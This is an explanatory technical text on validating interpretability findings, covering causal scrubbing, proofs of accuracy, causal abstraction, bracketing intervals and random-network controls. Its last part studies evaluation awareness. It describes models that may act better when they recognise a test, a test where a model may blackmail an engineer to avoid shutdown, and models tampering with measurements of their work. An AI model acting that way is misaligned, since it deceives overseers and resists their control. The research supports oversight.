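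Comparing the model's outputs before and after scrubbing, input by input, would catch both cases. Chan and colleagues mostly prefer the average loss, because matching every output would also require explaining noise in the model that doesn't affect its average performance. Some false hypotheses would also pass the input-by-input comparison. Suppose two components each contribute s to the output and a third contributes −s. A hypothesis that includes only one of the first two gives the right output if scrubbing draws the other two components' activations from the same random input, because their contributions cancel.

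Causal scrubbing can also fail to distinguish hypotheses that compute the same function on the tested inputs. Scheurer and colleagues wrote a program that tests whether 1/x₀ is less than 1/x₁, for whole numbers from 1 to 9. The hypothesis that it tests whether x₀ is greater than x₁ had a scrubbed loss of 0, because the two conditions always agree on these inputs. They can differ when negative numbers are allowed, as with x₀ = −1 and x₁ = 1. A researcher who treats the simpler formula as the program's actual method could therefore make wrong predictions about new inputs.

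The developers reply that such a hypothesis is too vague, since a single node covers the whole computation. If a hypothesis divides a sorting method into steps and maps each step to a component, scrubbing can show that the model sorts another way.

### Reading the score as a prediction

One of the developers later regretted presenting causal scrubbing as a test of hypotheses. In this developer's view, scrubbing calculates a strong prediction from a hypothesis, which the researcher compares with the model's behaviour. For the full parenthesis hypothesis, the predicted loss was 1.22 and the actual loss was 0.0003. The hypothesis is therefore wrong or incomplete somewhere, but the difference between the losses doesn't measure how much of it is right.

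Even if one prediction is correct, others may fail. One check, proposed in the appendix, is to let an opponent add details to the hypothesis and see whether the predicted loss changes. In the hash example, the opponent would add question difficulty. Scrubbing could then replace hard questions only with other hard questions, and the average would return from 2.6 to 0.25, showing that the original hypothesis had left out difficulty.

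This doesn't work for the sum. Any rule that makes two inputs equivalent lets each replace the other, so errors of 4 and 0 remain equally common. An opponent who could choose the worst permitted replacement for each input would raise the average error from 2 to 3. The appendix also leaves unsolved how to combine two hypotheses that divide the same model into incompatible sets of components.

### Proofs that bound a model's accuracy

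A stricter approach is to use an explanation to prove something about the model. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Their average accuracy was 99.92%. The explanation was that the head gives more attention to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of 1, and copies the number it attends to most.

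To turn this into a proof, the researchers write a program that calculates a number b from a model's weights, and prove that for any weights

b ≤ accuracy

When the explanation doesn't specify a value, the program uses the worst possible one, whereas causal scrubbing would use a random one. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation. A poor explanation can make b too low to be useful, but b still can't exceed the model's accuracy.

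They tried 102 proof strategies, including these:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy, average |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on all 16.8 million inputs | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up effects | about 2 million | 34.9% |

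The second proof works because, if this kind of network answers correctly on certain simpler inputs, it is guaranteed to answer correctly on more complicated ones. The proof also assumes the worst case for the order of the numbers. In an ablation, setting the effect of order on attention to zero left average accuracy at 99.93%, which suggested that order hardly matters, but a proof can't rely on that without checking it.

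The drop from 70.2% to 34.9% comes from assuming that several worst cases happen together. Suppose one part of a network contributes 5 in situation X and 1 in situation Y, while another contributes 0 in X and 4 in Y. Their sum is always 5. A proof that takes the minimum of each part separately can guarantee only 1 + 0 = 1. The better proofs reduce this loss by moving the average effect of one part into the calculation for the other.

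Such losses can add up quickly. When Gross and colleagues approximated several weight matrices separately and allowed for the worst combination of errors, the bound became useless, although the actual combined error was small. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why small errors don't build up through a network, which would make the method hard to extend to larger models.

The number b is a true lower bound on the model's accuracy, but not on how much of the model someone understands. Running the model on every input gives the best bound and requires no explanation. A better explanation gives a higher bound for a proof of a given length. Among proofs of the same type, the bound was generally tighter for models that matched the explanation more closely. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), researchers can use the same procedure to assess explanations they found by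 other methods.

### Alignments that fit any algorithm

Researchers can also start with an algorithm and use training to locate it in the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives a general theory for this. Under that theory, an algorithm abstracts a network if every change to one of the algorithm's variables corresponds to a change in the network with the same effect on the output.

To check whether a network implements an algorithm, researchers run the algorithm on one input but give one of its variables the value it has on another input. They make the corresponding swap in the network and see whether the two outputs match. The share of matches is the interchange intervention accuracy. Causal scrubbing, by contrast, doesn't compare the model's output with an output of the hypothesis.

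Because the variable may be spread over many neurons, distributed alignment search trains an invertible map that converts the activation into new coordinates, a few of which should hold the variable. The algorithm's output after each swap is the training label. Researchers normally restrict the map to rotations and similar linear changes of coordinates.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without this restriction, any network can be perfectly aligned with any algorithm that solves the same task, under a few assumptions. The set of possible inputs must be countable, as it is for text. At every layer, different inputs must give different activations, and for every output, some activation must produce it. The network also needs enough neurons, arranged in a suitable order, to accommodate the algorithm's steps.

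Like a perfect probe, a sufficiently flexible map can recover the input from the activation and compute the variable's value from it. After a swap, the map can return an activation that produces the output the algorithm requires, even if the network never computed the variable.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. They used the name-completion task and an algorithm with a single variable, the order in which the names appear. Flexible nonlinear maps reached an interchange intervention accuracy of about 100% on new examples, even in models with random weights. These maps also aligned the algorithm with the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect score on the largest model only once it was fully trained.

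The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that training will find it or that the map will work on new inputs. On a simpler task, one of the three algorithms stayed at about 50% with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues think their nonlinear map wasn't powerful enough for that algorithm.

An unrestricted alignment is useless as an upper estimate because its score would be 100% for nearly any network and algorithm. A linear alignment can fail, so its score is more informative, but a low score could also mean that the network stores the variable nonlinearly. This is the dilemma in the paper's title, and it resembles the dispute over probe size. In 2025, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reported no known case of a pretrained language model storing a causal variable nonlinearly, although researchers had found one in small recurrent networks. The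 lack of known cases in language models gives some support to linear maps, but most researchers had searched only with linear maps.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement under interventions doesn't determine where each variable is in the network. To claim where the variables are, researchers have to assign each one a separate block of the network and show that changing the block has the same effect as changing the variable.

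### Many explanations for one network

In very small networks, researchers can check every possible explanation of a certain kind. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for networks that compute logical functions. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR perfectly.

They first searched for circuits that give the right output on their own. Many circuits did so without error, and each allowed several consistent ways to assign logical operations to its neurons. They then started with two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched each algorithm's variables. Both algorithms reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy, each at several places in the network.

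The output alone can't show which algorithm a network uses. XOR, for example, can be computed as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a". These formulas have different intermediate steps but always give the same result. Interventions on the intermediate steps should distinguish between them, yet in this network two algorithms passed every such test.

These explanations conflict because they describe different steps or place the same steps in different neurons. A researcher who found only one would have a perfect score and no sign that others existed. Méloux and colleagues suggest either accepting several explanations if they all predict and control the network well, or adding stricter criteria. The networks were tiny, so the number of alternatives in a language model is unknown, and checking them all would be infeasible.

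The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, from November 2026, still names causal scrubbing and interchange interventions as two popular ways to validate an explanation. Newer work scores how faithfully a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, and benchmarks such as MIB compare circuit-finding methods across tasks. A guaranteed margin on such a score, such as Asiaee's, wouldn't resolve a conflict like the one between the two XOR algorithms.

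A co-author of *Causal Scrubbing* later wrote that the team had stopped working on interpretability partly because of the negative results. The co-author thought nobody had produced a very faithful and fully understandable explanation of any model beyond toy examples, and recommended judging methods for studying a model's internals by what they let people do, such as detect when a model has tampered with the measurements used to check its work.

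## Reading the gap, and recognising when both estimates are wrong

A researcher who has an upper and a lower estimate still has to work out why they differ or agree. Several mistakes can produce the same pair of scores, and telling those mistakes apart takes further measurements.

### The same unit and the same test data

Both figures need to be in the same unit as Q. If Q is the best accuracy a linear reader can reach on plain sentences about cities, both methods should classify the same held-out sentences about cities. If Q is in bits, both methods must produce probabilities. A direction found without labels gives only a number for each sentence, so the researcher has to fit a curve to convert these numbers into probabilities. Fitting the curve takes some labels, but they set only its steepness and midpoint. She should fit it on sentences outside the test set and report that she used their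 labels.

### A confidence interval for Q

Suppose the lower estimate L is 0.70, with a standard error of 0.015, and the upper estimate U is 0.90, with a standard error of 0.010. Accuracies measured on about 900 sentences have errors of this size. Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, give a 95% interval for Q in this situation:

from L − c × SE(L) to U + c × SE(U)

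The multiplier c solves

Φ(c + (U − L) / larger SE) − Φ(−c) = 0.95

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Here the gap is 0.20/0.015 = 13.3 standard errors, so the first term is practically 1 and c is 1.645. The interval runs from 0.70 − 0.025 = 0.675 to 0.90 + 0.016 = 0.916.

An ordinary 95% interval uses 1.96 because it allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side. But Q can't be close to both ends of a wide bracket. If Q is near 0.90, the lower estimate will almost never exceed it, so the interval can allow the full 5% chance of error at the upper end. As the gap shrinks, c rises towards 1.96. For estimates of 0.70 and 0.71 with the same standard errors, c would be about 1.73.

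The interval is meant to contain Q, not the whole range between the two bounds. *Uniform Confidence Bands for Infinite-Dimensional Partially Identified Parameters* (2026) calls it a standard tool. *Estimating the Intensive Margin Effect in Panel Data Settings* (2025) gives the same formula but wrongly states that the interval contains the whole range at the chosen rate. With c = 1.645, it does so only about 90% of the time. To contain the whole range 95% of the time, the interval would need c = 1.96 and would run from 0.671 to 0.920.

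More test sentences would shrink the interval only to 0.70–0.90, just as a larger poll did not narrow the pollster's range.

The 95% confidence level also assumes that L and U estimate true bounds on Q. If the labelled probe was too weak and the correct value is 0.95, a larger test set makes the interval more likely to exclude it.

The standard errors may also leave out the main source of variation. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied directions meant to show whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Each direction was the difference between average activations on two sets of prompts, and Noël kept the tasks the same while changing only the wording around them. With 36 pairs of wordings and four models, differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores. Noël calculated how reliably the scores compare models, on a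 scale from 0 to 1. Reliability was 0.018 with one pair of wordings, and would rise only to 0.021 with unlimited test items but to 0.541 with unlimited wordings. These values depend heavily on the models. Across three series of models, reliability with one wording ranged from 0.012 to 0.263. When prompts are part of the method, researchers should therefore repeat the measurement with several wordings and include that variation in the standard error.

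### Adding supervision one step at a time

A single gap combines the effects of everything that separates the two methods. To see which of them matter, a researcher can move from the unlabelled method to the strongest labelled one in steps. The scores below are invented. They are accuracies on the same 900 sentences, half of them true, for a trained model and for a network of the same design with random weights:

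| Method | What it adds | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| First principal component | (no labels) | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Best single SAE latent | Labels to choose the latent | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Sparse probe on 16 latents | A combination of latents | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Linear probe | The whole activation | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Small nonlinear probe | Nonlinearity | 0.90 | 0.77 |

The rise from 0.62 to 0.70 has two possible causes, because the researcher both used labels and switched from a principal component to an SAE latent. She can separate them by using labels to choose the best of the first 50 principal components. If that component scores 0.69 on new sentences, choosing with labels explains nearly all of the rise, and the property was present but not the most salient one.

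The rise to 0.81 suggests that the property is spread over several latents, as the order of the names was in the SAEs that Makelov and colleagues trained. Alternatively, each of the 16 latents might track a different cue that correlates with truth.

To explain the rise to 0.88, the researcher can train a linear probe on the SAE's full reconstruction of the activation. If this probe scores 0.87, the missing information was in the other latents. If it scores 0.82, the SAE mostly failed to reconstruct that information.

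The last rise is only 0.02, so she needs to check that it isn't noise. Suppose that only the nonlinear probe is right on 30 sentences and only the linear probe is right on 12. The difference is 18/900 = 0.02, and its standard error is

√(42 − 18²/900) / 900 = 0.007

If the probes had been tested on different sentences, the standard error would be about 0.015, and a difference of 0.02 could easily be due to chance. Testing them on the same sentences removes the variation caused by some sentences being harder than others.

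From the first row to the last, accuracy rises by 0.28 in the trained model and by 0.26 in the untrained one, so most of the gap reflects what labels and stronger readers add on any network of this design. Combining latents is the only step that adds clearly more in the trained model (0.11, against 0.06 in the untrained one). The effect of training is mainly the difference between the trained and untrained columns, which is 0.10 to 0.15 in every row. These subtractions are crude because a score near 1 has less room to rise.

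The steps also aren't strictly nested, since a sparse probe on an SAE can do better than a linear probe. The rise from adding a method can depend on which methods came before it. Researchers can insert other steps, such as the easy-task probe that Canavan and colleagues used.

### A wide gap

With scores of 0.62 and 0.90, the researcher may conclude that a labelled reader can predict truth from the activation much better than this unlabelled method can. The scores don't justify concluding that the model represents truth weakly. Even if both are true bounds, they also give no reason to think that Q is probably near the midpoint of 0.76.

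The lower estimate may be far too low, as it was when Wen and colleagues tested their method on poems about the sun. The upper estimate may also be far too high if the labelled probe relies on the wording of the sentences.

The next measurement depends on which explanation is more plausible. If the wording might predict the labels, the researcher can build test sentences in which it doesn't, but she must then measure both estimates again because Q is now defined over different sentences. If the labelled score falls to 0.72 while the unlabelled one stays at 0.62, most of the original gap came from the wording. If salience is the more likely cause, she can hold the competing feature constant and run the unlabelled method again.

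Neither measurement shows whether the model uses the property. For that, she needs an intervention along the direction that the labelled probe found.

### A narrow gap

Agreement between the two methods is easy to mistake for accuracy. Suppose both estimates contain the same error s, in addition to errors of their own:

U = Q + s + u

L = Q + s − v

The gap is U − L = u + v. The shared error s cancels, so s could be large even when the gap is zero.

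The format of a text can cause such an error. Suppose half of 1,000 statements are true. In 950 of them, the format matches the label, with true statements written as bullet points and false ones as ordinary paragraphs. In the other 50, the formats are reversed. A classifier that detects only bullet points is therefore right 95% of the time. A labelled probe may learn to detect bullet points because they predict the labels, and an unlabelled method may find the same feature because it is the most prominent difference between the activations. If both do, each scores 95% and the interval for Q runs only from 0.936 to 0.964, although neither method has detected truth.

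If the researcher tests both methods on data where half of the true statements and half of the false ones are bullet points, both score 50%. A format detector's accuracy equals the share of examples in which format and label match.

The 50 mismatched statements in the original data were already a warning, because a format detector gets all of them wrong, while a method that reads truth should do about as well on them as on the others. Reporting accuracy separately for matched and mismatched examples takes no extra effort, but the researcher must first have thought of the feature that separates them.

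Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, found a real case using probes trained with labels on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The probes learned to separate benchmark questions from ordinary user requests, using training data in which the format always matched the label. When Devbunova had the user requests rewritten in benchmark format, the probe at one layer classified 94.5% of them as tests, but it classified none of the benchmark questions in conversational format as tests. Averaged over the four combinations of format and label, its accuracy was 51%.

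A fall to about 50% shows that the probe relied on format, not that the model lacks the property. A new probe that Devbunova trained on all four combinations was right on 98% of held-out examples. However, each combination had its own source or rewriting step, so this probe may have learned to recognise those instead of the property.

Several other causes can make both estimates wrong together:

- Wrong labels affect both scores. If 10% of the test labels are wrong at random, a perfect reader scores 90%, and a reader that is really right 80% of the time scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. If annotators tend to mark confident statements as true, both scores can instead be too high. Independent annotators can relabel a random sample to check for this.
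- Both methods may read the same unsuitable layer. The property might appear only later in the network, or take a different form there, as it did for negated sentences in the experiments by Poulis and colleagues. Repeating both measurements at several layers would reveal this.
- Both methods may see the same narrow data. A direction for truth in sentences about cities may really track whether a city and a country often appear together. Testing both methods on other topics and on negated sentences makes this less likely.
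- Both methods may depend on the same prompt wording. When Noël computed a direction twice with the same wording, from separate halves of the items, the two versions had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different wordings had an average cosine of only 0.37. Repeating a measurement with the same wording is therefore a poor check on it.

A narrow gap is evidence that both methods found something that predicts these labels about equally well on these data. To support a claim about the property itself, the researcher should next test both methods on data where the most likely shared source of error is absent. If both scores hold up, that source of error becomes a much less plausible explanation for the agreement, although others may remain.

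### Crossed estimates

Sometimes the lower estimate is above the upper one. Scores of L = 0.82 and U = 0.80, each with a standard error of 0.010, may be in the wrong order by chance. Subtracting 1.64 standard errors from L and adding 1.64 to U gives an interval from 0.804 to 0.816, which is about a third as wide as the ordinary 95% interval for either score alone.

This precision is false. Stoye (2020) explains in *A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters* that a very short interval can result from wrong assumptions, and that the interval disappears if the estimates cross further. He also points out that the Imbens–Manski interval needs an extra condition when the gap is small. In practice, this condition holds only if the way the estimates are constructed prevents the upper one from falling below the lower one. The pollster's estimates can't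 cross, because the number of silent people is never negative, but estimates from two separately trained methods can.

Stoye's solution adds a second interval around a weighted average of the two estimates:

(SE(U) × L + SE(L) × U) / (SE(L) + SE(U))

In the example, this average is 0.81. If the two errors are independent, its standard error is 0.007 and its 95% interval runs from 0.796 to 0.824. The researcher reports everything that either interval covers, which here is that same range. Scores from the same test set usually have correlated errors, which makes the average's interval somewhat wider.

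Stoye developed the method after de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth obtained crossed estimates in an economics experiment that bounded people's behaviour using separate groups of participants. In a task with no bonus for effort, the lower estimate was 0.343 and the upper one 0.331. Stoye's interval runs from 0.318 to 0.356, and the crossing was small enough to be due to chance.

If L = 0.85 and U = 0.80, chance is unlikely to explain why the lower bound estimate is higher. With independent errors, the difference of 0.05 has a standard error of 0.014, so it is about 3.5 standard errors from zero. Stoye's interval still exists, but he warns that the meaning of the weighted average may be unclear when the assumptions are wrong. For a bracketing argument, the researcher should conclude that at least one estimate is not the bound she assumed it was, and should not report a range for Q.

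The labelled probe may have had too few examples, or it may belong to a weaker family than the unlabelled method. The unlabelled score may be inflated, for example if the researcher used the test set to choose the method's sign or its best run. A useful next step is to give the unlabelled method's output to the labelled probe as an extra input. With enough training data, the probe should then do at least as well as the unlabelled method, because it can copy that input. If its score rises to 0.87 on new data, the original probe was missing something that the unlabelled method had found.

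When Q is the best accuracy any linear reader can reach and both methods are linear, both estimates are lower bounds, so it is not surprising that they cross. The researcher can keep 0.85 as the better bound.

### Two scores no better than a control baseline

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard software reported brain activity related to the emotions in the photographs. The software had tested many small regions separately without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared active by chance.

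*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a paper from December 2025, uses "dead salmon" for a similar result in a neural network that contains no relevant mechanism. It cites earlier work in which maps of important image regions, probes, SAEs, circuit searches and causal abstraction all gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. For their own demonstration, the researchers recorded an untrained BERT's activations on 300 sentences from film reviews. Several principal components of the activations correlated, at the usual 5% significance level, with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted this label better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations, but the probe's result is harder to dismiss, because even random layers pass on some information about which words are in a sentence, and words such as "awful" predict the label.

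The paper proposes a test that compares the trained network with many untrained ones. The researchers apply the same method to B networks of the same design with new random weights, and calculate

p = (1 + number of untrained networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If 3 out of 100 untrained networks match the trained one, p is (3 + 1)/(100 + 1), or about 0.04. Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen level, however many untrained networks are used.

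A researcher who tests every layer still has to correct for the number of layers. With 100 untrained networks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0099. The simplest correction multiplies this by the number of layers, which gives 0.12 for a 12-layer network, so no layer could pass at the 5% level. She would need at least 239 untrained networks. Alternatively, she can compare the best layer of the trained network with the best layer of each untrained one, which requires only one test.

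The researchers applied their test to three probing tasks, each with 100 random networks:

- For the sentiment of film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the untrained networks. The later layers did show a growing advantage.
- For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers were significantly better than the untrained networks.
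- For the coordinates of places, the researchers kept the word vectors of Pythia-160m and randomised the layers above them. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance, and after the random layers a probe could still explain about 38%. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones.

This test measures how much training added to the score, so a layer that fails it may still contain the property. The paper makes this point about parts of speech, which a probe can often read from the word vectors and can still read after the vectors pass through random layers. If both estimates are no better than an untrained network's, a researcher can conclude only that her measurements give no evidence that the model learned the property. She should then choose examples in which the words alone don't determine the answer, or use conditional probing to measure what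 the activation adds to the word vectors.

Different controls rule out different explanations:

| Control | What a clearly higher score for the real case suggests |
|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The score is not due to chance or to the selection of layers and latents |
| New random weights everywhere | Training contributed to the score |
| Trained word vectors, random layers above | The trained layers contributed, not only the word vectors |
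| A partly trained version | Later training contributed |
| Random rotation of the activations | The result depends on particular neurons |

The paper suggests all of these controls, but not all of them suit every method. For example, a rotation doesn't change how well the best linear probe can do, so it isn't a useful baseline for linear probes.

SAEs also need an untrained baseline, both for their accuracy on labelled properties and for how interpretable their latents appear. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of those models. They had a language model describe each latent, then measured how well the description identified the tokens on which the latent was active. In the largest model, the scores for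 the trained and randomised versions overlapped. As a further control, they replaced each word's vector with fresh noise every time the word occurred, and the scores fell to near chance.

Many latents in the randomised models responded to just one or a few tokens, which makes them easy to describe. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. Counting the different tokens that activate a latent can therefore reveal a difference that the description scores do not show. For example, if a supposed truth latent is active only on the word "correct", it is probably a word detector.

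A control should also go through the same selection as the real result. Noël re-examined a 2026 study by Manek, whose directions came from pairs of prompts that differed only in the answer letter. For the control, Noël randomly reversed the difference within each pair before averaging, which removes the direction's meaning but keeps everything else. In eight combinations of model and prompt layout, these meaningless directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. The score was the AUC's largest distance above or below 0.5 at any layer, so even a random direction had many chances to score well. The test prompts were also easy to separate, since a classifier that used only their words reached an AUC of 0.993.

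### Testing the procedure where the answer is known

Researchers can check the whole procedure on data for which they know Q. Suppose a researcher creates artificial activations by adding a vector v for true statements and −v for false ones, plus random noise with a standard deviation of σ in every direction. If both labels are equally common, the best possible accuracy is

Φ(length of v / σ)

When v has length σ, the correct value is 84%. If the data also contain a second feature that is unrelated to truth and twice as strong, PCA finds that feature instead, so the lower estimate is about 50%. A labelled probe trained on too few examples might score 80%. With 900 test examples, the interval from these two scores would run from about 47% to 82% and exclude the correct value.

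If the researcher repeats this on 200 artificial datasets, a sound 95% interval should contain the correct value in about 190 of them. A much lower count shows that the procedure is too confident. She can also vary the number of labels, the strength of the second feature and how often it matches the label to see which causes the failures. But artificial data contain only the problems their designer thought of, so a procedure that passes this test may still fail on a real model.

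A more realistic test uses a language model that researchers have trained further on planted content, such as a set of false facts about baking. They then check whether each method finds the facts. This test can show that a method misses something, but it doesn't provide a value of Q to check an interval against, because the researchers don't know how many bits about the facts a particular layer carries.

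Planted contents may also be unusually easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models with planted facts, harmful advice, secret words or preferences. The researchers compared each model's activations with those of the original model on the first few tokens of random, unrelated web text. The average difference alone revealed the subject of the extra training. When they added this difference to the activations of the model with false facts about baking, a request for a joke about a physicist produced text about cakes. An AI agent with access to such results identified specific planted details over 30 times better than agents that could only prompt the models.

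If planted contents are this salient, unlabelled methods will do better on them than on most of what a model learns in ordinary training. The lower estimate will then be closer to the upper one, so a researcher who calibrates on such models will expect gaps that are too small. Mixing unrelated text into the extra training removed most of the effect, although some models then learned the planted content less well. The researcher can plant the same content with different amounts of unrelated text and record how quickly the unlabelled method's score falls as the traces weaken.

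## A worked case: does a model recognise that it is being tested?

Developers test a language model before releasing it, and the results are informative only if the model behaves the same way in ordinary use. A model that recognises a test might behave better during it. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness and estimate it by counting how often the model's own text mentions a test, by searching its activations for the idea without using labels, or by training a probe on labelled examples. The obvious way to bracket evaluation awareness is to use the count of mentions as the lower estimate and one of the other two measures as the upper estimate.

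Let Q be the share of transcripts in which the model, at some point in its response, represents the situation as a test.

### Counting what the model writes

One model can recognise tests more often than another yet mention them less. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Anthropic models by the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute asked the models about an interaction afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Spontaneous mentions of a test fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6.

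The 45.5% is not an upper bound on Q, because a model could deny what it had noticed, which would make the figure too low. The figure could also be too high, since the question may lead the model to combine clues that it had ignored while responding.

Donnelly and colleagues call the rate of spontaneous mentions a lower bound. That is correct if every counted mention reflects real recognition. Whether it does depends on the judge, usually another language model that reads the text. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, had GPT-5.4 score the same outputs under two sets of instructions. Under the strict instructions, it counted only reasoning tied to being tested or observed. Under the loose ones, it rated how strongly the text showed evaluation awareness. For the Olmo 3 models further trained as assistants, about 3–6% of outputs scored above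 zero under the strict instructions and 57–67% under the loose ones. The researchers then read 80 outputs, from Olmo and Qwen models, that had scored 0 under the strict instructions and at least 75 out of 100 under the loose ones. Only four explicitly mentioned an evaluation, and most of the others were about following instructions or staying in an assigned role. With the loose instructions, the supposed lower bound could easily be above Q.

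### Natural language autoencoders

The unlabelled reader in this case is a natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic researchers introduced in May 2026. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two language models. The verbalizer V receives one activation a from the model under study and writes a few short paragraphs describing it. The reconstructor R receives only this description and produces an activation. Training minimises the average of

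‖a − R(V(a))‖²

The reconstructor learns by regression to reproduce the original activation. The verbalizer learns by trial and error, receiving a higher reward when its description leads to a closer reconstruction. The finished autoencoders explained 60% to 80% of the variance, compared with none for a reconstructor that always produced the average activation.

The training uses no labels for evaluation awareness, but other parts of the method depend on human choices. Both parts start as copies of the model under study, and the verbalizer initially wrote nonsense, so the researchers first trained both parts on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked Claude to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a text. They also used another language model to decide which of the finished descriptions refer to a test. This grader agreed with two of the researchers on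 97% of 186 descriptions.

A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that the training rewards descriptions that identify an activation, whether or not they describe it correctly. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "an AI safety test" for every activation from a chemistry question and for nothing else. The reconstructor could learn what the phrase stands for and rebuild those activations well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so the verbalizer and reconstructor don't seem to rely on a hidden code. But translating a consistently wrong phrase might not make reconstruction much worse either.

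The descriptions often include false details about the text, such as quotations that aren't in it, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Claims were more reliable when they were about the general theme rather than specific details, and when they recurred over several tokens. These results cover only claims about the text, because nobody has correct answers to compare with claims about what the model is thinking.

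The verbalizer might also make an inference that the model under study did not make. Some of its descriptions named SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. The activation might encode only that the text is a bug report about the Django web framework, and the verbalizer could supply the benchmark's name from its own training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that such inferences are possible in principle.

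Critics also suspect that such verbalizers merely rewrite the nearby text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) offers some evidence against this. It covers twelve models that researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. Verbalizers trained on the original models, before this extra training, named the word at 14% to 27% of token positions. A verbalizer that only copied the text couldn't have named the word, although one that guessed it from the hints could have.

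### Fifty tokens per transcript

To measure evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and flagged the transcript if the description of any of them referred to a test. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model's text never mentioned a test. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, the share was 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, where the model never mentioned being tested, and 26% on SWE-bench Verified.

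For comparison, they flagged 2 of 50 coding transcripts from real use inside the company, or 4%, and took this as the approximate noise level. Each transcript has 50 chances to trigger the flag, so a very small error rate is enough to produce 4%. If a share p of tokens gives a false alarm, independently of one another, the share of transcripts with at least one is

1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰

With p = 0.08%, or one token in 1,250, and 50 tokens per transcript, the share of transcripts flagged is 1 − 0.9992⁵⁰ = 3.9%. With 500 tokens per transcript, the same error rate would flag 33%, so a flagged share is hard to interpret without the token count. At 50 tokens per transcript and under the same assumption, the 16% and 26% flagged on the two tests correspond to only 0.35% and 0.60% of tokens.

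The noise level is also uncertain. Two cases out of 50 give a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5% to 14%, so a flagged share of 6% on an evaluation may not be above the noise, while 26% probably is. The errors also don't look random, because both flagged transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations. False alarms that depend on the topic could be more common in a dramatic test scenario than in everyday coding. The researchers partly addressed this by including real conversations with harmful requests. The flagged share was low in all the real-use data, and below 1% on ordinary conversations from Claude.ai.

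### The blackmail test

On one evaluation the order of the estimates reversed, and being tested came up more often in the model's text than in the reading of its activations. In this evaluation, the model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair, and the researchers see whether it threatens to expose him.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attribute this mainly to sampling. The responses run to thousands of tokens, and only a small part of each mentions a test. Suppose the relevant passage takes up 20 tokens of a 4,000-token response, or 0.5%. The chance that a random sample of 50 tokens includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰ = 22%. If the recognition showed only in that passage, a perfect reader of the sampled tokens would miss it in 78% of the transcripts, while a judge reading the whole text would find it in all of them.

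Sampling can't be the whole explanation, however, because even the descriptions of tokens right next to the mention didn't refer to a test. The verbalizer evidently left out something the model had just written. So the activation reading can be below Q, and sampling more tokens would only partly correct it. On this evaluation, the mentions give the better lower estimate, provided the judge counted them correctly.

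### Three checks without an answer key

Since nobody can observe Q, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether their measure moved in the expected direction when they changed conditions that should affect recognition:

- The flagged share was generally higher on tests than on transcripts from real use.
- They computed a direction from prompts with and without a statement that the model is being tested, and added it to the activations or subtracted it. On six evaluations, adding it raised the flagged share and subtracting it lowered the share.
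- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. A multiple-choice chemistry problem, for example, became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The flagged share fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though some of the differences were within the noise.

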